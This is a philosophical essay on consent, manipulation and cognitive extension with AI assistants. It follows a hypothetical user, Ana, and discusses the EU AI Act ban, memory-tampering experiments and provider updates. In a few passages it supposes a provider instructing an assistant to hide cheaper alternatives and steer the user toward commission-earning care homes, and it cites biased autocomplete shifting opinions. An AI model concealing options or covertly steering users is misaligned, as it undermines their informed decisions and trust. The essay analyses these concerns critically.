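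Someone who authorizes a plan also takes on some responsibility for it and gives another person the authority to carry it out, which is more than going along with it. A child who submits to a principal's spanking hasn't given permission for it, and Faden and Beauchamp think patients often submit to doctors in much the same way. Ana takes on responsibility and gives authority, and believing that the idea was hers probably makes her more willing to take responsibility.

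When Faden and Beauchamp call it "a matter of indifference where or how the proposal being authorized originates", they are arguing that doctor and patient needn't reach a decision together. A patient normally knows that the operation was the surgeon's idea, but Ana is wrong about whose idea the home was. Their remark therefore doesn't settle the case in her favor, and we still need to ask whether her mistake means that any of the conditions isn't met.

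Forgetting the source doesn't affect Ana's intention. Beauchamp and Childress, in *Respect for Autonomy*, treat intention as all or nothing and count an act as intentional if it matches the person's own conception of what she is doing. Ana thinks she is signing a contract with a care home, and she is, so she signs it intentionally.

Forgetting an influence also doesn't turn it into control. Beauchamp and Childress describe a patient with back pain who wanted to go back to wearing a brace, which had worked before. An eminent surgeon, the only one in her city suited to treat her, all but insisted on an operation, and she was psychologically unable to refuse. Ana, by contrast, ignored her assistant's mention of a home and could have gone on ignoring it. If that influence wasn't controlling in March, it didn't become controlling when she forgot it. If the provider had told the assistant to hide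 the cheaper carers, the influence may have been controlling all along, even if she had remembered the reply. Forgetting makes such control harder to discover, because Ana has no reason to look for it.

Her understanding is more vulnerable. Beauchamp and Childress require only substantial understanding, since people rarely understand everything they sign. Millum and Bromwich (2018), in *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, require less. On their view, a person must understand that she is consenting, how to give or refuse consent, and what she is consenting to. Ana easily meets that standard. Other philosophers also expect her to understand the risks, benefits and alternatives. She may know the fees, the notice period and how many staff work at night, and still be wrong about who first thought of the home. Whether that mistake matters depends on whether the origin of the idea is a *material*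 fact, meaning one that bears on her decision.

### When the origin of an idea is material

A reasonable test is whether knowing the origin would change how far Ana trusts the idea. A calculation with invented numbers shows how it could. Suppose she starts out thinking it equally likely that a home is or isn't the best choice. Suppose also that any one opinion, hers or the assistant's, is three times as likely to favor a home if a home really is best. In April she believes that two separate opinions favor it, because she thought of the home herself and the assistant agreed when she asked. If the opinions are independent, the odds multiply:

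$$\frac{P(\text{home is best})}{P(\text{home is not best})} = 1 \times 3 \times 3 = 9$$

and she should be 90 percent sure. If her opinion merely repeats the assistant's, she has only one opinion to go on. The odds are then 3 to 1, and she should be 75 percent sure. (The truth is probably somewhere between, since she did a good deal of thinking of her own.)

Now suppose she visits the home, talks to residents' families and asks her mother's doctor, and what she learns is twenty times more likely if the home is the best choice than if it isn't. She now puts the odds at 180 to 1 (99.4 percent), when they should be 60 to 1 (98.4 percent). Her mistake about the origin raised her confidence by fifteen percentage points before she checked, but by only about one point afterward.

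Checking the reasons therefore makes the origin much less important, but only if Ana checks them without relying on the same assistant. Even then, she may not discover what was left out. She could inspect the home carefully and still not learn that the assistant never mentioned a cheaper carer. If she knew that the idea came from a company that earns money from care homes, she might look for one. When the source had a reason to hide the alternatives, the origin remains material even for a careful person.

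On the extended mind view, the less a user checks what an assistant tells her, the closer the assistant comes to being part of her mind. But less checking may also make her consent depend more on knowing which ideas came from the assistant.

Ana's consent can be valid even if she doesn't know a material fact. In *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, Dougherty (2020) argues that people who seek consent have a duty to help the other person decide well. If their failure to do so explains why that person agreed, they can't appeal to the agreement. In his example, a patient who is unwilling to become sterile signs a consent form for prostate removal after his physician fails to mention that it will make him sterile, so his consent is invalid. If the missing information would have made no difference to his decision, he could complain of negligence, but not that the physician had treated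 him against his expressed will. By this standard, Ana's consent might be valid even if seeing the March reply would have made her trust the idea less, because she would have signed anyway.

It also matters who failed to tell Ana. Dougherty compares two researchers who give patients radium enemas. The first works in 1900 and doesn't know that radioactivity is dangerous. The second works in 2000, knows the danger and doesn't mention it, and only this researcher breaches a duty. The care home is like the researcher in 1900, because it can't know what Ana read in March. The assistant's provider, however, may still have the conversation on its servers. If Ana lets the assistant pay the deposit, the provider relies on her consent too, and we could reasonably expect it to remind her. The forgotten reply might then undermine her permission to the assistant but not her contract with the home.

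Dougherty adds that nobody can rely on a choice if they know that the person making it was in too poor a position to choose, even if they did nothing to put her there. If Ana's brother phoned the manager with proof that a paid recommendation had misled her, the home could no longer rely on her signature alone.

There is a case for keeping the list of material facts short. Miller and Wertheimer, in *The Fair Transaction Model of Informed Consent*, object that requiring substantial understanding can stop people from taking part in research when they would rather go ahead knowing less. Ana, whose mother keeps falling, would be right to be annoyed if someone told her she couldn't sign until she had traced where her opinion came from.

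### What her signature does

Philosophers also disagree about what consent is. *The Ontology of Consent* (Alexander, 2014) treats it as the mental state of waiving one's objection to something, and a signature as only evidence of that state. Others think that consent, like a promise, is an act that must be communicated, so nobody can consent just by thinking. *Consent Does Not Require Communication* (Alexander, Hurd and Westen) accepts that promises must be communicated but denies that consent must be.

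In *Defective Normative Powers*, Renzo (2022) tests these accounts with a parent who sees on a security camera that an estranged son is about to take money from the car. The parent can't contact him but doesn't want him to become a thief, and so decides to let him have the money. If consent is a mental state, the son takes the money with his parent's consent, though he doesn't know it. If consent requires communication, he takes it without consent, even though the parent has decided to let him have it.

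Manson and O'Neill treat consent as a waiver, by which people set aside particular obligations, prohibitions or rights "in controlled and specific ways". For example, surgeons normally may not cut people open, and a patient who consents lifts that prohibition for one operation. A waiver depends on good communication, so Manson and O'Neill emphasize whether what people told each other was intelligible, relevant, accurate and honest.

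On the day Ana signs, all three accounts support the same conclusion. She has waived her objection, told the home so and set aside specific prohibitions, and none of this requires her to know where the idea came from. The accounts diverge if she changes her mind. Suppose her brother shows her the March reply late that night. She feels the assistant talked her into it and decides against the home, but tells nobody. At eight the next morning, the home's van arrives for her mother's furniture.

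If consent is a mental state, Ana has stopped consenting and the movers are acting without her permission, although nobody would blame them for trusting her signature. If it is a communicated act, her consent stands until she tells the home otherwise. A waiver also stands until she tells them, but it covers only what the home made clear to her, so it would let the movers take the furniture but wouldn't let the home sell her phone number under a clause no ordinary reader could follow.

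The disagreement matters for assistants that predict what people want. If consent is only a state of mind, an assistant that knew Ana well enough could correctly conclude that she had consented before she said anything. If the assistant were part of her mind, its stored note that she agrees might even be part of her consent. Both conclusions would be convenient for a provider. That seems a good reason to require assistants to wait until the user communicates permission, whichever account of consent is true.

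Renzo's own view lies between the two he tests. He argues that full-blooded consent requires the person who receives it to be sensitive to what the other person has in mind. Without that sensitivity, the consent is *defective*. It still changes what is permissible but leaves a duty to apologize, make amends or at least explain. Renzo is writing about people, but the idea fits software well. An assistant that pays a deposit whenever somebody taps "yes" is responding to the tap, regardless of what the user meant by it. Even if Ana consented to the payment, the provider could still owe her an explanation.

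### The action, the terms and the influence

Ana's signature permits the home to care for her mother. She separately accepted the assistant provider's terms when she opened her account, and those may let the company store her conversations or train models on them. Probably nobody has ever asked her whether the assistant may influence her opinions.

The problem with Ana's acceptance of the terms is that she didn't read them. Source misattribution played no part, because she accepted them before she had forgotten anything. Dougherty argues that people who choose not to read a disclosure of reasonable length take responsibility for their ignorance, provided that the other side disclosed what it should. Ana therefore can't complain about a term stated plainly on the first page, but she might be able to complain about one on page forty. Beauchamp and Childress point out that a patient who signs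 an unread form may be autonomously trusting the doctor without having authorized the particular procedure. Similarly, Ana may be trusting the provider in general without agreeing to each use of her data.

Influence is different because it usually doesn't require permission. A friend who recommends a film violates no right, and neither does an assistant that openly gives Ana reasons to consider a home. Manipulation does seem to require permission. A smoker could give that permission, for example, by asking an app to use every trick it has to make her quit.

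Agreeing to receive "suggestions" doesn't go nearly that far. In another of Dougherty's cases, Taylor asks to surprise Cameron without saying how, and Cameron agrees. If Taylor then punched Cameron, Cameron could reasonably say that this wasn't the sort of surprise anyone had in mind. Ana could make the same objection if the provider steered her toward homes that earn it a commission and then pointed to its terms.

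### Consent before and after heavy use

When Ana opened her account, she couldn't foresee how a month of evening conversations with the assistant would affect her views. By April she knew the assistant much better, but she was judging it using opinions it had helped form, so she was never both well informed about it and independent of its influence.

Doctors face a similar difficulty. Beauchamp and Childress describe a twenty-eight-year-old man with diabetes who was blind, couldn't walk and decided to stop kidney dialysis. His wife and his physician agreed not to restart it even if he asked, because kidney failure can alter a person's mental state. As he was dying, he woke in pain and asked for dialysis. They kept to the agreement, and he died four hours later. Beauchamp and Childress find this understandable but think his wife and physician should have restarted dialysis to clear the urea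 from his blood and then asked whether he had really changed his mind, since he could always have refused it again.

That approach removes the influence and then has the person decide again, favoring neither the earlier decision nor the later one. Ana could try something similar by spending two weeks away from the assistant before she signs. A break wouldn't remove opinions the way dialysis removes urea, but it would at least show whether her view holds up without nightly reinforcement.

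We have no general reason to prefer what Ana wanted first. Beauchamp and Childress cite Agnieszka Jaworska's example of a patient who has always opposed invasive treatment at the end of life, then asks for it because he finds he cares more about a few extra days than he expected. They regard an out-of-character choice as a reason to ask more questions, not as proof that something has gone wrong. Ana's change of mind about care homes is also a reason to ask her questions, and she may still hold her new view after answering them.

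Consent in advance works best for narrow matters whose effects are easy to foresee. In January, Ana can sensibly authorize the assistant to reorder her mother's prescriptions all year, but not to act on whatever she comes to want, because she doesn't know what that will be. Setting a condition in advance is more promising. For example, she might ask the assistant to make sure she has talked to her brother before it helps her sign anything on her mother's behalf. She can do this without predicting how her opinions will change, as long as she accepts that they might.

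Asking users to renew their consent every few months addresses the other half of the problem. By then Ana has seen how the assistant behaves, so she knows better what she is agreeing to. But the assistant has also influenced her more by each renewal, and if the question comes too often she will tap "yes" without reading it. Beauchamp and Childress discuss a *sliding scale*, on which doctors require patients to show more ability to decide as the risks of a decision rise. Providers could adapt this by seldom asking about small things, such as suggested wording, and asking searching questions before a user makes a major decision, such as giving up her mother's apartment.

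Renewing consent is more useful for letting people refuse than for confirming that they agree. Dougherty argues that a refusal can count under conditions in which consent would not. Medical staff might be allowed to give anti-nausea medicine to a patient who asks for it while too drunk to give valid consent, but that doesn't mean they could force it on her if she refused. By the same reasoning, a provider should accept an influenced user's "no", but treat her "yes" as weaker evidence that nothing is wrong. Periodic renewal would then protect people who have come to object, but do little for those who have grown fond of something they would once have turned down.

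### Why disclosure isn't enough

Faden and Beauchamp deny that the concept of informed consent includes disclosure. A physician who needs an operation, for example, may already know everything a colleague could tell her. But Ana misremembers where her idea came from, and the provider may hold the only record. Unless she happens to scroll back, she will learn the truth only if the provider or the assistant tells her, so disclosure is necessary in practice even if the concept of consent doesn't require it.

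Telling people something doesn't ensure that they understand it. Dougherty imagines a refugee trapped under rubble and a medic who doesn't speak the same language. The medic can move the refugee at once, with a 50 percent risk of paralysis. Waiting for engineers would lower that risk, but the shelter has a 10 percent chance of collapsing first. The medic could also prop up the building, but that would crush the refugee's foot. The medic's gestures can convey only the offer to move the refugee, who replies with a thumbs-up. Although the medic has done everything possible to inform the refugee, Dougherty thinks the consent is invalid because the refugee doesn't know about the risk or the alternatives.

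Ana was told too early that the reply came from the assistant. It was plainly labeled when it appeared on her screen in March, and she understood the label. But she needs to know the source when she signs. Even then, like the people whom researchers warned about biased autocomplete, she might not change her mind.

Disclosure might also fail to correct a different false belief. Practical Ethics' *Undisclosed Conversational AIs* (2024) argues that companies diminish users' autonomy if they don't disclose that a conversation partner is an AI, because users then act on a false belief. It cites a study in which people could tell whether they were talking to a human or an AI only 60 percent of the time. In *Anthropomorphism, False Beliefs, and Conversational AIs* (2025), the philosopher Beatrice Marchegiani argues that chatbots also undermine users' autonomy through false beliefs about how human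 the chatbots are. Ana knows that she is using a program, but when it told her that she wasn't being selfish, she may have felt relieved partly because it seemed to understand what looking after a parent is like.

A label may not prevent this. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) suggest that because people normally meet fluent, responsive language only from other people, they may keep responding to a program as if it had a humanlike mind even when they know what it is. They call this *linguistic pareidolia*, by analogy with seeing faces in clouds.

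One reply to Marchegiani is that everybody acts on false beliefs, most of which don't harm anyone's autonomy. A patient who wrongly thinks that her dentist loves sailing can still consent to a filling. A false belief should count against her consent only if her decision depends on it, which is the same test that applies to the origin of an idea. Ana's mistaken belief that there was sympathy behind the words she was given matters if she stopped worrying only because "someone who understood" had told her to, but not if she would have found the same words just as convincing in a leaflet.

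Ana's main mistake is forgetting the assistant's part altogether, which is also the opposite of seeing it as too much of a person. A user who sees her assistant as a wise friend at least remembers that somebody advised her, and can wonder about the friend's motives. Making assistants less humanlike could therefore make users less likely to mistake them for people but more likely to forget that they gave advice, though this is only a guess.

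### The European Union's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act, reproduced in *Prohibited AI practices*, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behavior by "appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision". The ban can apply even if nobody intended this effect. The person must also make a decision she would not otherwise have made, in a way that causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Both conditions were already in the provisional text in Algolia's *Prohibited Artificial Intelligence Practices*. The preamble, as given in *AI Act Documents*, mentions harm to physical health, psychological health and finances.

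According to the law firm Freshfields's summary of the European Commission's guidelines, a subliminal technique can influence people who remain unaware of the influence, how it works or its effects. A purposefully manipulative technique is designed to influence or control behavior, or objectively aims to. Incidental manipulation may fall outside the ban. Deceptive techniques involve false or misleading information. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the Commission requires a causal link in addition to the four conditions it lists.

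Ana's month with the assistant almost certainly falls outside the ban. She read the suggestion consciously, nobody designed it to manipulate her, it contained nothing false, and the home may be good for her mother. Forgetting a suggestion later doesn't make it subliminal. The biased autocomplete tools are a harder case. Users could see every word, but most were unaware of the effect on their opinions, which might be enough under the definition Freshfields reports. It would be hard to show that a half-point shift in someone's view of standardized testing was a significant harm. If the provider had told Ana's assistant to hide the cheaper carers, and she had lost her savings as a result, the ban might well apply.

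The ban has been in force since February 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026) reports that the Commission and national authorities began enforcing the Act on August 2, 2026. Companies that violate the ban face fines of up to €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the penalties are so severe, the Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* call for a narrow interpretation of the bans. They give the example of a chatbot, whose provider should take proportionate measures against harmful manipulation, such as safer design, transparency and user control, before releasing it. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the guidelines are non-binding.

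*New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) describes two further EU rules that took effect on December 2, 2026. The first bans AI systems that generate realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent". Article 5(1)(a) has no such exception for consent, so a provider probably couldn't excuse manipulation by pointing to a box the user once ticked. The second rule ended a grace period for older systems, whose providers must now mark AI-generated output in machine-readable form. The marking may help people identify a text, but Ana no longer has the text, only the idea she took from it.

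Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to a national authority. Even if a provider had secretly steered Ana toward the home, she would be unlikely to complain, because she believes she thought of it herself. The authorities can also investigate on their own initiative, and in a case like hers the investigation would probably have to start with them.

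## Who may change an assistant that a user thinks with

Ana gave the care home written permission to look after her mother. Nobody has asked her permission to change the assistant that keeps her mother's medication schedule, yet overnight its provider could rearrange the schedule, replace the model that answers Ana's questions about it, or close the service.

If the schedule is part of her memory, such a change might be as serious as tampering with her brain. Clark and Chalmers raised this possibility at the end of their paper, and later writers have tried to turn their remark into rules.

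### Treating an update like surgery

Vold and Hernández-Orallo, who introduced the idea of AI extenders, propose the strictest rule. In a 2022 passage that Clowes and colleagues quote, they argue that a manufacturer's software and hardware become part of the user's mind, so there should be "no updates, discontinuations or access to the data" without her informed consent. They say that, on a strict interpretation of the extended mind thesis, modifying an AI extender is comparable to modifying the brain.

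*AI Extenders*, an earlier paper by the same pair, helps explain why they include discontinuation. By its definition, an extender's whole benefit disappears when the extender is absent. The user can lose more than that benefit if an ability she once had has weakened in the meantime. Hernández-Orallo and Vold therefore recommend that developers build extenders so that removing one doesn't disable its user.

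According to Clowes and colleagues, Carter and Palermos argued in 2016 that deliberately destroying a smartphone that has become part of someone's mind could be as abhorrent as a neurological assault. This is most convincing when somebody means to hurt the owner. If Ana's brother deleted the schedule to punish her, "vandalism" would seem too weak a word. A provider that retires an old model usually has no such aim, so "assault" seems the wrong word even if the change harms her.

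The law already treats some objects that people wear or carry as extensions of the person. Chatterjee (2026), in *From Extended Personality to Extended Minds*, argues that it should treat objects that extend the mind in the same way. Unlawfully damaging Otto's notebook would then be a bodily violation, like battery or false imprisonment. Reading it without authorization, which today is only an invasion of privacy, would be a cognitive invasion, like coercion or compelled speech. Because the proposal covers only unlawful or unauthorized acts, it would give Ana limited protection. A hacker who altered her schedule would face a graver charge, but if her contract allows the provider to update the assistant, the update is neither unlawful nor unauthorized. Chatterjee's proposal would make existing wrongs more serious but would not create new ones, as Vold and Hernández-Orallo's rule would.

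### Adding a word to people's notes

Clark and Chalmers asked whether Otto would believe a new entry if someone tampered with his notebook, and they left the question open. If a belief requires past endorsement, he wouldn't, because he never accepted the entry. Without that requirement, he might believe it as soon as the intruder wrote it.

*Offloading Memory Leaves Us Vulnerable to Memory Manipulation* (Risko, Kelly and colleagues, 2019) reports the Waterloo study that Frankel describes, in which researchers tampered with real people's notes. In the first experiment, 72 students listened to a list of about twenty unrelated words and typed each one into a computer file. The screen then went dark while they counted backward by sevens for 30 seconds. When the file reappeared, they wrote down the words they had heard and rated their confidence in each from 0 to 100 percent. The researchers left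 the file unchanged in the first three rounds, which gave the students reason to trust it. In the fourth round, a researcher added a word at the beginning or in the middle of the list while the students were counting.

All 72 students wrote down the added word. Their average confidence that they had heard it was 79 percent when it was in the middle of the list and 46 percent when it came first, compared with 89 percent for words they had heard. Copying a word doesn't prove that a student believed they had heard it, and 19 students gave the added word a confidence of zero. But few students reported anything odd about the list. Even when the researchers said they might have added a word and asked which one, only 28 percent identified it when it was in the middle and 53 percent when it came first.

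The third experiment avoided the problem of copying. Its 120 participants judged each word separately while they could still see their files, and 78 percent said the added word had been on the original list, most of them with the highest confidence. When the researchers took the files away and tested memory alone, nearly half still accepted the added word, compared with 70 percent for genuine words from that list and 4 percent for entirely new words. In the second experiment, which had only 40 participants, people accepted the added word almost as often as the genuine ones.

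This makes the puzzle about Otto less important in practice. Once a person has read and remembered the false entry, the belief is in her head, so a defender of embedded cognition would also say she has it. The two sides can disagree only about the time before she reads it.

A stray word on a list is harmless, and Ana would probably question a dose ten times the usual size. But Risko and colleagues expect people to be more vulnerable in daily life than the students were, because days or months may pass before they consult a note, whereas the students waited less than a minute. The experiments also tested only additions. Clowes and colleagues report that Carter distinguishes manipulation that gives a person new beliefs from manipulation that erases old ones. A deleted entry might be even harder to notice, because nothing on the page would look unfamiliar.

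### Correcting an error without asking

Anyone who wants to ban such tampering has to say how it differs from maintenance. Clowes and colleagues adapt an example of Clark's, in which someone wears a display that supplies information about women's basketball whenever she needs it. Suppose she relies on it enough for the information to count as her beliefs, and the manufacturer finds a bug that makes some of it wrong. Fixing the bug without asking her changes her beliefs without her consent. Yet she uses the display because she wants accurate information, and Clowes and colleagues think leaving the error in place might be just as objectionable as malicious tampering.

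A defender of the strict rule could answer that Ana consented in advance by choosing a product meant to be accurate. That is plausible for basketball scores, because she knows what kind of change to expect and would have no reason to refuse it. It is much less plausible for entries she wrote herself. If the provider "corrected" an unusual dose in her schedule, it might overrule a doctor who prescribed that dose on purpose. Advance consent also gives a provider a reason to call every change a correction. A new model that recommends care homes more readily might correct a bias or introduce one, and Ana never agreed to let the provider decide which.

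The example also poses a problem for the comparison with surgery. A surgeon who secretly corrected a sleeping patient's false beliefs about basketball would wrong her, even if every new belief were true. If we don't object to the software fix, either we are relying on the user's advance consent or we don't really regard the display as part of her mind.

Some changes can't be put off. Clowes and colleagues point out that a manufacturer may have a duty to repair a security flaw, since leaving it open would let hackers tamper with the app. Apps also depend on other online services, and may stop working if they aren't updated when those services change. A user who refuses the update can then lose the tool she wanted to preserve. But accepting it can leave a skilled user temporarily worse at her own work, because people need practice before they can use a rearranged app smoothly.

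### Protecting minds without inspecting them

The strict rule is also hard to follow because a provider has to know whom it protects. Palermos has proposed that only the person whose mind a resource extends should be able to access it, which Clowes and colleagues call the For My Eyes Only principle. They imagine an employee of a cloud-computing company who wants to respect this principle. The company's servers hold millions of files, some of which may be parts of people's minds while others are old receipts. The employee can't tell which are which without monitoring the people who use them, so following the principle would require the kind of surveillance it is meant to prevent.

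The principle also fits shared resources badly. DBpedia, a version of Wikipedia that computers can read, could in theory be part of many people's minds at once. Restricting access to it would protect nobody's secrets and would stop the public from finding mistakes. Private data, by contrast, needs more protection than the removal of users' names, because a company could still train a system on the data and use that system to influence the same people.

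A more modest rule might avoid these problems by requiring providers to give notice of important changes, keep the previous version available for a while, and let users take their data elsewhere. Because every user would have the same rights, a provider wouldn't need to learn whose mind extends into its servers. Some users who hardly care about the assistant would get more protection than they need, but notices and downloads would cost the provider little, though keeping old versions available would cost more.

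Clowes and colleagues doubt that notice would help the basketball fan, who would surely welcome the correction. They also worry that a manufacturer must know who its users are to contact them, but the app can display a notice to whoever opens it. Experiments by Risko and colleagues suggest that notice could matter even when nobody would object to the change. People often remember what they read in an external store. Correcting the app doesn't correct a false fact that a user has already memorized, so she needs to know that it was wrong.

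Some evidence suggests that telling people about tampering helps them detect it later. Pereira, Kelly and colleagues (2021), in *On our susceptibility to external memory store manipulation*, repeated the tampering experiment, told people what had happened, and then tampered again. Among 32 students, the share who accepted the added word fell from 94 to 72 percent. In a larger online experiment, it fell from 78 to 41 percent among people who were told, but only from 65 to 58 percent among those who weren't. Neither informed group became much more suspicious of the genuine words, so telling them about the tampering seems to have helped them distinguish genuine words from added ones.

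Warnings about biased autocomplete had no such effect, possibly because people using autocomplete had no record of what they would otherwise have thought, whereas Pereira and colleagues' participants had heard the original words and could compare them with the file. A useful notice would therefore tell Ana what changed and give her something to compare it with, for example "We changed how the assistant reads doses, and here is your schedule before and after" rather than "We've improved your experience." Judging by the remaining 41 percent, even a good notice would miss many people.

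With notice, careful users also know when to test the assistant again. If Ana has checked its answers against the pharmacist's, those checks are out of date once the model changes.

Users who can choose between versions of an assistant should still not be able to insist on keeping a security flaw, and a provider should not have to keep supplying information it knows is false. The choice is most valuable when an update changes the assistant's advice or manner, because reasonable users may disagree about whether the new version is better. Providers could offer old versions only for a limited time, since otherwise they would have to maintain every model they ever released.

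Export works well for some things and poorly for others. Ana's schedule is a list of names, doses and times, so another program could easily take it over. Her evening conversations with the assistant, in which she weighed carers against care homes, are harder to move. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* points out that an assistant's memory features preserve a model of the user but not the environment she was thinking in, and that rebuilding that environment loses things only she would notice. A downloaded transcript would show what the old assistant answered in March, but she couldn't use it to get her next question answered in the same way.

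The modest rule therefore answers the monitoring objection well. It can also allow for corrected facts if it requires notice of corrections rather than permission. It helps least when someone relies on how a particular model responds, because no file contains that.

### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI retired its GPT-4o model in 2026. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* reports that this affected an estimated 800,000 users and led to a significant public backlash. Users said they knew what they had been talking to and that something in the interaction had mattered to them. The paper objects that commentators treated the complaints as proof of dangerous dependency rather than listening to them as testimony about a loss.

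The complaints are evidence that people valued GPT-4o, but they don't show that it was part of anyone's mind. One user may have worked through problems with it in a way no other model supported. Another may have missed its company, or its praise, since an earlier update had made it inclined to flatter. Both have lost something, but the first may need time to find another way of working, while the second may need support that no replacement model should try to provide. Asking users what they can no longer do, as well as how they feel, would help distinguish these cases.

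If Vold and Hernández-Orallo's rule applied to all these users, OpenAI would have needed consent from each of them, and a single refusal could have obliged it to keep the model running. Clowes and colleagues describe a similar conflict on a small scale. A company tests a memory app with a few people who have Alzheimer's disease, and they come to rely on it. The company then redesigns the app so that millions can use it, and can no longer afford to maintain the prototype. Someone who judges actions by their overall results might accept the harm to the first users, but someone who believes in a strict duty not to damage people's minds would forbid the change, even if millions then went without the app.

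*The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* proposes that a provider owes users an account when it unilaterally restricts, on a large scale, systems they have come to think with. The provider should explain what it is changing, whose thinking the change affects, why the change is justified, and how people can consent or object. This requirement limits the provider's discretion without giving users a veto. The paper bases it on *cognitive liberty*, the right to control one's own mental processes without interference.

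Owing a user an account is less demanding than needing her consent, so one user couldn't stop a change that benefits everyone else. It also doesn't require surveillance, because users can say what they would lose. But a company could write a polished explanation and carry on as planned. The paper itself objects that the institutions imposing such restrictions also decide whether cognitive liberty applies to them. An account would be worth more if somebody outside the company could reject it, or if the company had to change its plans when users showed that they would lose an important ability.

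Research on other tools suggests that such losses can be real. *Is AI making us stupid?*, by Cash, Kelly and colleagues, describes doctors who used an AI tool to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. In the three months before the tool arrived, the doctors found adenomas in about 28.4 percent of patients. Over the next three months they used the tool for some patients but not others, and found adenomas in only 22.4 percent of those they examined without it. If the tool caused the drop, the doctors lost more than its benefit when they worked without it, which Hernández-Orallo and Vold's definition allows. The researchers compared the two periods after the fact, so something else may have changed, but the result is a reason to take sudden withdrawal seriously.

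How people use a tool affects what they lose when it is taken away. Cash and colleagues also discuss high-school students who practiced mathematics with an AI tool that could solve the problems for them. When these students took a test without it, they did worse than classmates who had never had AI. Students whose AI tutor asked questions and filled gaps in their knowledge, without giving answers, did no worse than those classmates. A provider that plans to retire an assistant could therefore reduce the harm by helping people practice what they will soon have to do without it.

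Advance notice should help for the same reason. *Let it go*, a study of how trusted reminders affect the way people keep intentions in mind, found that people did worse when reliable reminders unexpectedly disappeared, possibly because they had put less effort into remembering. In another of Pereira and colleagues' experiments, the researchers told some participants that they wouldn't get their file back, then returned it with an extra word. Of these participants, 44 percent accepted the word, compared with 66 percent of the others. They may have tried harder to remember the list once they expected to lose it. If Ana knew that the assistant would close in a month, she could learn the schedule or at least print it.

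### Whether existing law is enough

A defender of embedded cognition can accept all of this evidence and still reject the comparison with brain surgery. Clowes and colleagues expect such a critic to say that the law already gives significant protection to people's property. That may be enough for Otto, who owns his notebook. Ana owns her phone but not the model on the provider's servers, so the critic would have to rely on contract law, which can hold the provider to its promises, and consumer law, which can limit unfair terms. Judges could apply these laws without deciding where Ana's mind ends, which they might have to do under Chatterjee's proposal.

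These laws might put too low a value on what people lose. Otto's notebook might cost three dollars, and Ana's subscription little more, but a refund wouldn't restore his memories or her ability to manage her mother's medicines. The critic has a good answer to this. Stealing a wheelchair is much worse than stealing a bicycle of the same price because the owner depends on what the wheelchair enables her to do, and this is true whether or not it is part of her body.

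*AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar point about thinking, using the example of a taxi driver who navigates a city expertly with an AI app but would have almost no navigation skill without it. Her ability to act depends on the app, whether the app is part of her thinking or only influences it.

The choice between the two views matters more when the user has no identifiable loss. Drayson and Clark, in *Augmentation, agency, and the spreading of the mental state*, suggest that the claim that minds are extended may have more significant ethical implications than the claim that they are merely embedded. Suppose that an employee of the provider reads Ana's schedule out of curiosity and changes nothing. He has invaded her privacy if the schedule is a file, but he has read her mind if it is part of her memory. The choice also matters when the provider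 makes an improvement that the user didn't request, since we would object to this much more strongly in a brain than in a tool.

Contract and consumer law could in principle be enough to deal with changes and withdrawals that do harm people, but in practice that depends on what they require. A contract that lets the provider change anything at any time gives Ana very little protection. Lawmakers could require a month's notice before a provider replaces or retires a model, a plain description of what will change, and a copy of the user's data in a form that other programs can read. They could require this without deciding whether Ana's schedule is part of her mind.

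## Ways to keep the user's own judgment identifiable

Notifying Ana of updates would protect her from unannounced changes to the assistant, but not from mistaking its ideas for her own. To help with that, someone has to record who contributed what while it is still possible to tell, or find a way to test her judgment without knowing which ideas were hers. Most of the practical work on records comes from software for writers, because contributions are easier to trace in a text than in someone's thinking.

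### Records of who contributed what

Zindulka and colleagues conclude that even honest people can't reliably disclose from memory what an AI contributed to their work, and that software may have to keep a log. A log would mainly help the assistant interpret the user's requests by letting it account for its own earlier suggestions.

*The HaLLMark Effect* (Hoque, Shelton and colleagues, 2023) describes a writing program that keeps such a log. HaLLMark places a text editor beside OpenAI's GPT-4 and a history of the session. When a writer pastes in GPT-4's text, the program colors it orange and links it to the prompt that produced it. If she rewrites part of the passage, that part loses its color and counts as hers. She can also mark text by hand as influenced by the AI. The researchers tried to detect influence automatically, but the methods weren't reliable enough.

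Thirteen published creative writers each spent 20 minutes on a story with HaLLMark and 20 minutes on another with an ordinary chat interface. On average, GPT-4's wording made up 13.7 percent of the stories written with the ordinary interface and 3.5 percent of those written with HaLLMark. Writers also said they would be more comfortable publishing the HaLLMark story under their own names, rating their comfort at 4.9 out of 7, compared with 3.4 for the other story. The margins of error for these two ratings overlap, so the drop in AI text is the clearer result.

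The writers may have relied on GPT-4's *ideas* just as much, since they asked it for new content about six times per story with either interface. One writer said that the highlighted text "encouraged me to modify text generated by the machine", so some of GPT-4's ideas may have stayed in the stories after rewording removed the highlighting. In Stark's experiments, people who improved someone else's idea were more likely to claim it as their own later. A log that credits users with whatever they reword could therefore encourage them to mistake the AI's ideas for their own, which is the confusion it is supposed to prevent.

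*DraftMarks* (Siddiqui, Nasseri and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool for readers that uses marks resembling traces of work on paper. Masking tape covers text that an AI inserted, smudges show where it changed the tone, and dried glue shows where the writer discarded the AI's text. Clicking on eraser crumbs reveals the writer's prompts. If the writer agrees, the software tracks keystrokes and attributes to the AI any text it can't match to them. By that rule, the words "care home" would be Ana's in April because she typed them.

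The researchers gave 70 people who write for work a 600-word essay that someone had written with ChatGPT. Half read it with DraftMarks, and the rest read it with the AI's sentences highlighted and the chat log alongside. On seven questions about the essay and how it was written, the DraftMarks group averaged 4.29 right answers and the others 2.86. Yet both groups felt they had enough information to assess the writing process, with average ratings of 5.7 and 5.2 out of 7.

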